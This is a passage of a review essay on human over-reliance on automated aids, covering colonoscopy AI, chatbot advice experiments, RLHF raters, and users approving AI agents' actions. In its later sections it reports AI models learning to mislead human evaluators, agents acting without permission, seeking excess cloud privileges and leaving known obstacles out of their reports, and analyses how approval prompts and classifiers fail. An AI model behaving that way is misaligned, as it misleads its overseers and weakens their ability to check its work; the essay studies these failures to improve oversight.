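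Later studies have not found the same decline. Okumura and colleagues, in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), followed a Japanese centre for three years after it installed AI in half of its examination rooms. Among 4,712 matched patients, detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who had started with high detection rates improved. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about those results, points out that doctors found significantly more large adenomas without AI than with it, and more than twice as many invasive cancers. The letter suggests that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. Since the patients were matched and not randomly assigned, some of the difference could be due to which patients were examined in which rooms.

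*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a direct test. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The table gives the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
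|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors find more polyps, as the baggage aid had helped the students, but it did not help the experienced doctors. Neither group was significantly worse after the AI was removed. The inexperienced doctors' small improvement disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor had done each examination. These doctors were also still learning the job, which could have hidden a loss of skill, and three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

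For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with any change between a fall to about 23% and a rise to about 31%. The best estimate is close to no change, but a drop nearly as large as the Polish one is possible. The timing also differed, because the Polish doctors were using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear after the AI is removed. That would fit a change in attention better than a loss of knowledge.

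AI may even help people learn. In a retrospective study of six doctors, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that those who had trained with AI later performed higher-quality colonoscopies. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review from September 2026, calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent, which is fair. There is reason to watch for deskilling in experienced doctors who use AI every day, but there is no good estimate of its size.

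Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals measure performance separately with and without AI, and schedule regular work or simulation with the system off. Bainbridge similarly proposed in 1983 that plant operators take manual control for a period in every shift. In colonoscopy, regular work without AI would also produce the missing data, because a hospital that uses AI for every patient cannot tell whether its doctors still find adenomas without it.

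## People who check a chatbot's answers

People who ask a chatbot a question often can't check the answer against something they can see, as a radiologist can by looking again at an image when she doubts a computer's mark, because they asked about something they didn't know. The same person may judge a chatbot's answers well on one subject and badly on another, though the answers look much the same. Chatbot users usually have more time than a pilot or a missile crew, but checking takes the effort they hoped to save by asking.

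### Puzzles with an unreliable assistant

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) report three experiments with 1,372 people and 9,593 answers. They preregistered all three, recording their predictions in advance. Each person tried seven puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem, in which a wrong answer comes to mind first. Most people could also open a chat window with ChatGPT (GPT-4o) and were free to ignore its answers. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short rationale each time.

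The first experiment took place in a laboratory with 359 people, a third of whom had no chatbot.

| | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

People opened the chat on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

The second figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people give the tempting wrong answer without help. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a fairer measure, although it includes puzzles on which people never opened the chat. If the chatbot affected only people who opened the chat, its wrong answers lowered their accuracy by about 27 percentage points and its right answers raised it by about 46.

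Like the radiologists' software, this chatbot could be unreliable and still help on average. By the formula used for the radiologists, it would have improved results unless it was wrong on more than about 64% of puzzles. When half its answers were wrong, people who had it solved about 51% of puzzles, about five points more than people without it. But their average confidence was 77%, compared with 65.3% for the others, a bigger difference than the one in accuracy. People who had received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

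In the second experiment, 485 people could use the chatbot on every puzzle except one, and about half of them had only 30 seconds per puzzle. The third experiment gave 450 people the same access to the chatbot, with no time limit. About half of them earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. The table shows the share of puzzles solved. The first column of results covers everyone on the puzzle without the chatbot, and the other columns cover only people who used it at least twice.

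| | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited time | 46.9% | 80.0% | 20.4% |
| 30 seconds | 32.6% | 71.3% | 12.1% |
| No rewards or feedback | 42.4% | 77.2% | 26.8% |
| Rewards and feedback | 64.2% | 84.8% | 40.6% |

Time pressure lowered accuracy throughout, but it did not make people follow wrong answers more often. They followed 72.3% of them with the time limit and 74.6% without it.

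Rewards and feedback helped more. People who opened the chat rejected 42.3% of its wrong answers, up from 20.0%, and also accepted slightly more of its right ones, so they had become better at telling the two apart rather than just more suspicious. Across all participants, accuracy when the chatbot was wrong was still below unaided accuracy, by about 12 points without rewards and feedback and about 19 points with them. The unaided figures rest on one puzzle per person. We also cannot tell from the experiment whether the money or the feedback caused the improvement, and in ordinary use people seldom learn immediately that a chatbot's answer was wrong.

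In the third experiment, people rated their confidence in each answer. Their confidence averaged 82.2% with the chatbot available and 77.5% without it, and was about the same whether the chatbot was right or wrong. Rewards and feedback did not reliably change it. In the second experiment, people gave only one overall rating, so the results cannot show how time pressure affected confidence in particular answers.

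### Whether "cognitive surrender" needs a third system

Shaw and Nave call this behaviour cognitive surrender, which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands part of a task to a tool such as a calculator but keeps thinking about the whole. When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they gave its answer in 73.2% of cases. They rejected its answer and solved the puzzle in 19.7%, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong in the remaining 7.1%.

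Shaw and Nave count the 73.2% as surrender, but people can reach the same wrong answer in different ways. One person may have copied the chatbot without thinking. Another may have thought of the tempting answer herself and taken the chatbot's agreement as confirmation. A third may have read the rationale carefully and found it convincing. A record of how people worked out their answers, like the record of opened readings in the simulated life-support system, would show how many of these answers were surrender.

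Shaw and Nave argue that psychology needs a third system because dual-process accounts assume all thinking happens inside the head, whereas a chatbot can supply a complete line of reasoning before a person has formed an intuition. They call this outside reasoning System 3. Wharton Executive Education (2026) presents their argument to managers as evidence that System 3 now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do.

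They consider automation bias too narrow a term because it refers to particular errors of omission and commission, whereas surrender is a general readiness to depend on AI. They also expected the third experiment to help settle the matter. If people follow a chatbot because of a rule of thumb about its accuracy, learning of its errors should make them defer to it less. Participants did defer less, though they didn't stop entirely, but people who revise a rule of thumb slowly would behave the same way.

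Automation bias describes the findings well, and they don't require a third system of thought. Skitka's students followed most of the wrong instructions from their flight-simulator aid, which could not hold a conversation. A person who accepts a chatbot's answer still judges, quickly or slowly, whether to trust it. If reasoning outside the head counts as a system of thought, then a well-informed colleague should count too. To show that chatbots have a new effect, an experiment would have to compare a chatbot with a simpler aid or a human adviser, and these three experiments did not.

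Chatbots have a broader scope than older aids such as cockpit warning systems, which cover a few kinds of event. A chatbot will answer almost any question, including ones that people would otherwise not have pursued.

### Answers in place of "I don't know"

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied this difference in five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that the AI model they used almost always got wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

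In the first two experiments, people without the AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6% and 3%. In a third experiment, access to the AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from about 30 to 76.

Some participants gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so they should have answered only when they were more than 50% sure. In the fourth experiment, reminders of these stakes before every question raised the share of questions declined from 2% to 8% among people with the AI, and from 32% to 41% among people without it. The reminders also led people to consult the AI less often. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, and people declined only 1% of questions when no money was at stake.

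These results do not measure how much harm chatbots do in ordinary use. The questions were chosen to make the AI fail, several stronger models got most of them right, and people can reasonably expect a chatbot to know about films. But these people did not have to answer, and many of them would have recognised that they didn't know if they had not seen an answer on the screen.

### Why fluent text is a poor cue

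People learn from a lifetime of judging one another's answers to treat fluency as a sign of knowledge. This is useful with human speakers, because someone who doesn't know a subject tends to hesitate, contradict herself or stay vague. But a chatbot can write a wrong answer as smoothly as a right one, so fluency no longer helps people tell which answers are correct.

Bayes' rule makes the point exact. The odds that an answer is right, once you have seen that it is fluent, are

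odds before × P(fluent, given right) / P(fluent, given wrong).

Suppose that among human answers 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones are fluent. Fluency then doubles the odds, and a listener who thought an answer 80% likely to be right should now think it 89% likely. If 95% of a chatbot's right answers and 95% of its wrong ones are fluent, the ratio is 1 and fluency adds nothing. A reader who carries over the habit from conversation will still go from 80% to 89%. (These percentages are invented.)

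*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) notes that fluent explanations make a model's output seem more credible. Readers' sense of having understood is no more reliable. According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), fluent help with office and research work leaves people feeling that they understand a great deal when they have learned the least. Marcoccia and colleagues add that language models tend not to express uncertainty, so their answers lack the hesitation that would have been a useful warning.

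Listed sources may be a better cue. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people relied less on wrong answers when the chatbot listed its sources. The chatbot did not explain how the sources supported its answer, so readers had to work that out themselves. If readers don't open the sources, the list is another sign of quality that a wrong answer can also have.

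### Intuitions that help people overrule an AI

People need some reason to doubt a wrong answer before they can reject it. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, looked for such reasons by asking 26 people to think aloud. In their paper, "intuition" covers any belief or rule of thumb that people bring to a decision, whether or not it comes to mind quickly.

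Half of the participants judged from census details whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The others guessed a person's profession from a short biography. Everyone judged 16 cases alone and then again with predictions from an AI, which got ten of them right. For eight cases, the AI's explanation showed how much weight it gave to each feature, such as age or a particular word. For the other eight, it showed two similar past cases, with the AI's prediction and the true answer for each.

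Participants drew on three kinds of intuition when they overruled the AI. Some had a strong view of the outcome. For example, one person knew that truck drivers can earn a lot and ignored a prediction of low earnings. Others disagreed with the weight that the AI gave to a feature. A third group noticed signs that a particular prediction was unreliable, or knew of the AI's general weaknesses, such as bias against one sex. Participants with only a weak view of the outcome examined the explanation more closely and usually deferred to the AI if they found no fault in it.

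| Task | Alone | With feature weights | With similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Profession | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% |

The AI alone scored 62.5%, so people who saw similar cases did better with the AI than either did alone. Feature weights made people more likely to accept wrong predictions. Chen and colleagues think the weights disrupted people's intuitions by drawing attention to details they would otherwise have overlooked. One participant complained that highlighted words made them "think less".

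The similar cases also contained a valid cue to the AI's failures. In this small sample, whenever the AI had been wrong about both similar cases, its current prediction was also wrong. Participants correctly overruled it in 20 of these 23 instances, but in only 14 of the 55 other instances where it was wrong.

Most participants had experience with machine learning, which may have helped them use the cue. There were only 26 participants, so the differences in accuracy are uncertain. Chatbot users also rarely get a list of similar questions with the true answers. They could make a rough substitute by asking the chatbot a few related questions that they can answer themselves. This would work only if errors on those questions predicted an error on the one they care about.

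*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion. In the paper's own study, 121 people read advice from three AI advisers on eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to accept a promotion or keep more time for the children. One adviser recommended the option that fitted the person's values but gave reasons that did not fit them. Another reasoned from the person's values but recommended the opposite option. The third fitted the person's values in both its recommendation and its reasons.

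When people chose which adviser to consult, they most often picked the one that shared their reasons but recommended the other option (40% of choices). That preference weakened when they imagined giving the same advisers new tasks. They wanted no adviser in 12% of choices about a consultation and in 38% of choices about letting the AI act on their behalf.

Many people are evidently willing to hear an AI disagree with them, which is encouraging. But the dilemmas had no correct answers, so the study measures which advisers people like and cannot show whether people are better at spotting bad advice when an adviser shares their reasons. An adviser that reasons from a person's own values may instead be more persuasive when it is wrong.

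### Making people think first

Explanations often fail because people treat them as a sign of competence without examining their content. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, therefore borrowed cognitive forcing from medicine, where it includes checklists and pauses before a diagnosis. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a lower-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

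Some people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. The others used one of three forcing designs, which made them click to see the suggestion, decide for themselves before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
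| Meals on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing reduced the share of wrong suggestions that people followed from 64% to 48%. It more than tripled correct answers on the meals where the AI was wrong, but people did much better on those meals with no AI. Accuracy across all meals barely changed. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of them, the averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy by about five points when the AI was right, which cancelled most of the gain.

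Users found the forcing designs more complex. They also liked and trusted them slightly less on average, though these differences could be due to chance. But people who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong. A company that chose its interface by user ratings could therefore choose the one with which users catch the fewest errors. The forcing designs also mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, and such people were already less likely to follow a wrong chatbot in Shaw and Nave's experiments.

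Later experiments suggest that the wording of the prompt shown to users matters. Many AI systems now present a plan before they start work, and a reader can approve a plausible plan as carelessly as a plausible answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested two kinds of question on 214 people who reviewed such plans for writing tasks. Some questions were about what the plan assumed, and others were about how the result would change if a key step were different. The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most and added no mental load. Asking both kinds may have been no better than asking about assumptions alone, or even worse. Participants found the questions about changing a step more helpful, which is another reason not to choose an interface by its ratings.

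*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused in judgements of whether psychiatric patients would become violent. Predicting violence is much harder than finding the potatoes on a plate, and Kahneman and Klein would expect people to have little skill at it because the cues are weak and the feedback is slow. Forcing makes people consult their own knowledge, so it cannot help if they have no relevant knowledge.

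*AI Watchdog* also cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI took less effort than solving the problem alone. This suggests that designers should make checking easy, for example by linking each claim to the sentence that supports it. But easy checking may not be enough. A line of arithmetic exposes most wrong answers to puzzles like Shaw and Nave's, yet people still followed them, presumably because nothing prompted them to check.

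*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends considering simpler measures, including warnings, extra clicks and removing the typing effects that make a chatbot seem human. In three experiments with medical scenarios, Vicente and Matute (2026) found that warnings reduced how much people adopted an AI's biases (*Warning people about the risk of AI error*). But putting the word "Verify" on every instruction did not help the students Skitka tested, so a warning may need to specify what kind of error to expect.

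Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people accepted good advice and rejected bad advice. Among the studies whose interventions they could classify, seven found that the intervention helped, five that it did harm and six that it had no clear effect. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, so the review offers little evidence about how experts would respond.

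### When a person and an AI do better together

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024) to test whether people and AI do better together than either does alone, which is a reason companies often give for using a human checker. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses came mainly in tasks that required a decision, while results were more promising in tasks that involved creating something, such as text or images. Combinations tended to gain when people alone were better than the AI, and to lose when the AI was better.

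Simple arithmetic explains much of this. Suppose an AI is right in a share p of cases, and a checker wrongly overrules it in a share f of those. She also corrects a share g of its errors. The pair beats the AI alone only if

g × (1 − p) > f × p.

The table assumes that she wrongly overrules 5% of right answers.

| AI's accuracy | Share of its errors she must correct to break even |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.5% |
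| 80% | 20% |
| 90% | 45% |
| 95% | 95% |
| 99% | Impossible |

With an AI that is right 99% of the time, she would introduce about five errors for every one she could remove. Even if she caught every mistake, she would have to wrongly overrule fewer than about 1% of right answers to improve the results. A checker who helped when chatbots were worse can therefore start to add more errors than she removes as they improve, even if her own ability stays the same.

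The calculation treats all errors as equal. A checker may still be worth having if she catches a rare but very harmful mistake, or if she sends doubtful cases for a second look instead of overruling the answer herself. Chen and colleagues' participants beat their AI partly because it was right only 62.5% of the time. It was right about 75–80% of the time on ordinary cases, but the researchers had deliberately included more of its mistakes.

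### Raters whose quick judgements train the model

Some people check chatbots' answers to train the chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters score answers or choose the better of two. Developers train a second model to predict those ratings, then adjust the chatbot so its answers get high predicted ratings. A mistake that raters make regularly can therefore change how the chatbot answers everyone, whereas an ordinary user's mistake affects one answer.

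Let a be the share of a chatbot's answers that are right, T the share of right answers that raters approve and F the share of wrong answers that they approve. Its overall approval is

a × T + (1 − a) × F.

Training can raise the approval rate by making more answers right or by making wrong answers more convincing. Suppose that half the answers are right and that raters approve 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, for an overall approval rate of 60%. If accuracy rises to 60%, approval rises to 64%. If accuracy stays at 50% but raters now approve 65% of wrong answers, approval rises to 72.5%. In this example, approval rises about three times as much when wrong answers become more convincing as when accuracy improves. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training favours whatever raters approve.

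A rater in a hurry has a higher F. She can see at once whether an answer is fluent, well organised and consistent with what she already believes, but she may need an hour to find out whether it is true. Her position is close to what Evans and Stanovich call a hostile environment, where cues mislead, except that her own past ratings have helped to create the misleading cues.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave evaluators three to ten minutes to judge each of the models' answers to programming problems or questions about a long text. After training on human feedback, the models' answers won more approval but were no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the texts and 18 for the programs. The models had become better at supporting wrong answers with selected evidence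 and at writing faulty programs that passed the evaluators' simple tests.

In 2025, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll checked the code for the 2024 experiments and reported serious bugs that had made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments and reran it, they did not find the effect, so the 2024 figures are a poor guide to the size of the problem. They did not dispute the general concern that training on human approval rewards misleading answers. That incentive exists whenever raters approve some wrong answers, and the participants studied by Shaw and Nave and by Marcoccia and colleagues accepted a great many.

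Giving raters more time would help only when they are able to find the error. Raters also seldom learn that an answer they approved was wrong. A developer can supply some of this feedback by mixing in answers it knows are wrong, much as airports insert artificial threats into X-ray images. This also lets the developer estimate F, but only for the kinds of error that someone has already caught.

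## People who approve the actions of AI agents

A chatbot's wrong answer does no harm until somebody acts on it, but an AI agent edits files, runs commands and sends data to other computers, and some of these actions can't be undone. InfoQ (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can fill in forms, update customer records, and install and test software. The person supervising an agent is usually also its user, who wants the job finished.

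### Approving steps, interrupting and reviewing results

A user can approve each step an AI agent takes, watch the agent and interrupt it, or check its finished work. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, began with step-by-step approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that by default the agent asked permission for every file it wrote and every command it ran, so users could not start a large task and leave. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two ways to avoid the prompts. Users could run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated space that is safe but takes work to set up, or switch off all permission checks, which is usually unsafe.

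In August 2026, Anthropic replaced step-by-step approval with auto mode as the default in Claude Code on most of its subscription plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that a separate classifier automatically checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. The agent then usually tries a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the ordinary approval prompts return. Some customers leave agents running for much longer than anyone could watch. At the company Nuro, for example, research agents work overnight and people review the finished code in the morning.

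Passi and Singh's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) divides oversight into auditing afterwards, monitoring in real time, and steering. Their analysis is based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, according to the Internet Society's announcement, *The Limits of Human Oversight in the Age of AI Agents*. The Internet Society adds that approval prompts and pause buttons work only if users can recognise a mistake and step in before its consequences spread.

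### How often users say yes

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites an earlier figure of 93% as evidence that people are not really checking. Anthropic also thinks such a high rate suggests that many users click by reflex.

The approval rate alone cannot show whether users are reading the prompts. Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous. A perfect supervisor would approve 99.9% of prompts, and someone who approved every prompt without reading it would approve 100%. A rise from 93% to 97% could mean that users had stopped reading or that the agent was proposing fewer bad commands.

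Users are much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presents for approval. A plan describes what the agent intends to do for users, who know best what they want but may not understand a technical command. People also reject plans because they have changed their minds or prefer another approach, so the 39% does not measure how well they catch errors.

Reviewing prompts also takes time. Anthropic says that prompts can require a developer to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. Spending 30 seconds on each of 200 prompts would take an hour and 40 minutes, nearly all of it on harmless commands.

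Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users supervise differently as they gain experience. The figures here come from a summary on the website jc-aiwiki. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with at least 750 did so in more than 40%. The interruption rate also rose, from 5% among people with about ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users.

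Experienced users may have learned when to step in, like the railway signallers who sat back until they expected trouble. But a user who approves every step can refuse one without interrupting, so some of the rise in interruptions probably comes from the switch to automatic approval. The number of interruptions also doesn't show whether they came at the right moments. Anthropic notes that manual approval was the default, so part of the move to automatic approval may reflect users setting the agent up the way they prefer. Users who never came to trust the agent may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session.

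According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some time switched off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Without an automatic check, these users would often have no check at all.

### A dangerous command among harmless ones

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study to measure how well people catch dangerous commands. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it ran nothing dangerous. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the command. An automatic check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

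| | Automatic check blocked it | Automatic check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If a rejection by either had been enough to stop a command, the testers and the automatic check together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. The testers added almost nothing to that total. Their rejections would have made a difference only for commands that the check allowed, and they rejected about 5% of those, compared with about 15% of the commands it blocked.

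Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session rejected it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who saw it after 50 or more prompts. This looks like fatigue or habit. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who approved everything quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. A developer might look harder at a command that could delete her own database. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in showing that its automatic check worked. Even so, the testers knew they were being evaluated and caught only 13.6% of the clearly dangerous commands. Developers would have to be much more motivated than the testers to be a dependable safeguard.

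The published results do not include how many harmless commands the testers or the automatic check rejected, so the sensitivity of either cannot be calculated. Ordinary users reject 3% of all prompts. If the testers rejected harmless commands at that rate, their d′ would be about 0.8 and their criterion about 1.5, which would mean they were poor at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones and also very reluctant to object. If they had been more willing to object, with the same sensitivity but a criterion of zero, they would have caught about 65% of dangerous commands but rejected 35% of harmless ones, which would make the agent almost unusable.

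Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the sessions with the automatic check. Users had chosen which method to use, and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. An AI model graded the harm.

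### Reviewing code that an agent wrote

Experienced programmers have had years of practice and feedback on code written by people. They learn that confused variable names, inconsistent style and a missing test often accompany deeper mistakes, because a programmer who is careless or out of her depth tends to show it in several ways. They also know their colleagues' weaknesses and can ask them why they wrote a piece of code.

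The cues that reviewers learn from code written by people probably apply only partly to code written by agents. A loop that runs one time too many is the same bug whoever wrote it, so knowing how programs fail is still useful. But an agent can write tidy, well-commented code whether or not it has understood the task, so tidiness is as poor a cue to understanding as a chatbot's fluency.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes research by Dhanorkar and colleagues on experienced developers who oversee coding agents. These developers used shortcuts, such as trusting an agent to follow its plan and assuming that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also became distant from the code they had to review, which made even simple problems hard to find. Experienced developers could rely too much on an agent when working in an unfamiliar programming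 language.

Shortcuts save time, and their use does not prove that developers miss more bugs than they would in a colleague's code. The value of a passed test depends on who wrote the test. Suppose that 70% of an agent's changes are correct and that correct changes always pass. If the tests catch 80% of the wrong changes, a change that passes is 92% likely to be correct. If the agent also wrote the tests and built the same misunderstanding into them, they might catch only 30% of the wrong changes. A change that passes would then be 77% likely to be correct, although the reviewer would see the same test result.

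A company can find out how good its reviewers are by planting known bugs in agents' code, much as airports test screeners with artificial threats. It would need to record how many bugs reviewers catch, how long they take and how often they object to correct code. It would also need to run the same test on code written by people, to tell whether reviewers missed a bug because of the agent's style or because the bug was hard to find.

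### Why experience teaches less than it seems to

Agents still fail at ordinary work often enough to give users some practice in judging them. InfoQ reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well agents use software. When an agent fills in half a form or builds a page that does not load, the user soon finds out. Dangerous actions are much rarer, so a user seldom sees one, like anyone who supervises a reliable machine. Her expertise can therefore become fractionated. She may be good at predicting which tasks an agent will finish but have no skill at recognising a command that will leak her data.

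People also miss some of their errors because the task still succeeds. Inside Anthropic, someone asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing information, and it tried to use a role that gave full administrative control of the cloud account. The automatic check stopped it. If a person had approved the role, the billing access would have worked and she would have had no reason to look again. The excess permission might have caused trouble months later, or never. A user who refuses a harmless command doesn't discover the mistake either, because the agent finds another way to do the work.

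What users do learn can quickly go out of date. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but withdrew it after safety tests, and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes acted without asking permission and did not always accurately report what it had or had not done.

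A user who returns after several hours usually starts with the agent's own summary, so it matters whether that summary reports problems. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents the November models as tools for professional work. The safety report published with them, *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), has a section on failures to report obstacles. Its main finding, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, is that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. Clubic's *GPT-6.2 arrive dans ChatGPT et Codex* adds that this happened in two tests. In one example, the file the model was supposed to edit was missing. Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex, its coding agent, reduced the problem.

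The two tests show that a cue can become less valid while the product looks much the same, though they don't show how often summaries are incomplete in ordinary work. A user who had checked dozens of GPT-6 Astra's summaries in October and found them complete would have had good reason to trust the next one. She might have kept trusting them after the update, when a summary that reported no problem was weaker evidence that there was none. She would do better to check the result itself, starting with whether the files she supplied were there and whether the agent used them.

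### Asking users for their reasons

Mitchell and Ghosh, of the AI company Hugging Face, and Passi, of the research institute Data & Society, argue in a position paper that repeated approval turns oversight into a routine. In their account, a user must pursue her own goal and also judge each action as an expert, while the agent produces plans, tool calls and results faster than she can read them. She therefore falls back on quick judgements and, like Bainbridge's plant operators, loses practice at the work she is judging.

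They add that careless approval could affect later models. If a developer treats each approval as a sign of success, training may favour the confident summaries and simple plans that tired people accept quickly. Hurried raters create the same incentive when a chatbot is trained, but the people approving an agent's actions are ordinary users who may not know that they are rating anything.

One of their remedies is cognitive forcing, which makes users think before they consent. When the stakes are high, an agent could ask what assumption the approval rests on or what evidence would change the user's mind, or have the user record a decision before seeing the agent's recommendation. Users would not have to give reasons for every trivial decision, as the Polish science site Kopalnia Wiedzy notes in its account of the paper. At 20 seconds each, giving reasons for 200 approvals a day would take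 more than an hour, and many people would soon type "looks fine" every time.

The paper includes no experiment. The closest test is the experiment on AI plans for writing tasks, where questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance. That result supports asking users for reasons when they review a plan. A single technical command is a harder case, because someone who does not know what the command does cannot say what her approval assumes, although being asked may at least make her notice that she does not know.

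The claim that oversight makes people worse at overseeing covers two effects, fading attention within a session and a lasting loss of skill, and the evidence for each is different. Anthropic's testers did worse after many prompts, which is consistent with fading attention. For lasting loss of skill, Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on users' own reports and on recordings of brain activity in people who used AI to write essays. Neither source shows that programmers lose the ability to recognise a bad command. The colonoscopy studies tested for loss of skill more directly, but their results conflict.

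Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. A search engine, they argue, returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the person must authorise while it is still working. They also think agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. Both points are reasonable, but they do not rule out adaptation. The users who moved from approving every step to watching and interrupting had already adapted, though it is unclear whether they adapted well.

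### Asking less often

The opposing view is that people should approve fewer actions, chosen more carefully. VKTR, a trade publication, quotes practitioners who would interrupt a person only for high-risk, high-impact events and use fixed rules to approve routine steps. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree. They recommend limits on what an agent may do without permission, automatic checks of anything that needs no human judgement, and reviews of related changes in batches. The two sides disagree mainly about how much to rely on the person's judgement once she is asked.

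A simple example shows the appeal of asking for approval less often. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, two of them dangerous, and a filter shows the user 90% of the dangerous actions and 2% of the harmless ones. She will see about 22 prompts, and roughly one in 12 will be dangerous, compared with one in 500 without the filter. If she has an hour, she can spend nearly three minutes on each prompt, instead of less than four seconds on each of the 1,000 actions. Because dangerous actions are more common among the prompts she sees, the prevalence effect should also make her more willing to object.

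The disadvantage is that nobody looks at the dangerous actions the filter misses. If the filter passes on a share s of dangerous actions, and the user catches a share h₁ of those, filtering beats asking about everything only if

s × h₁ > h₀,

where h₀ is the share she would catch if she saw every prompt. With figures like those in Anthropic's experiment, s is 0.89 and h₀ is 0.136, so h₁ has to exceed only about 15%. That is a low bar for someone with far more time per prompt.

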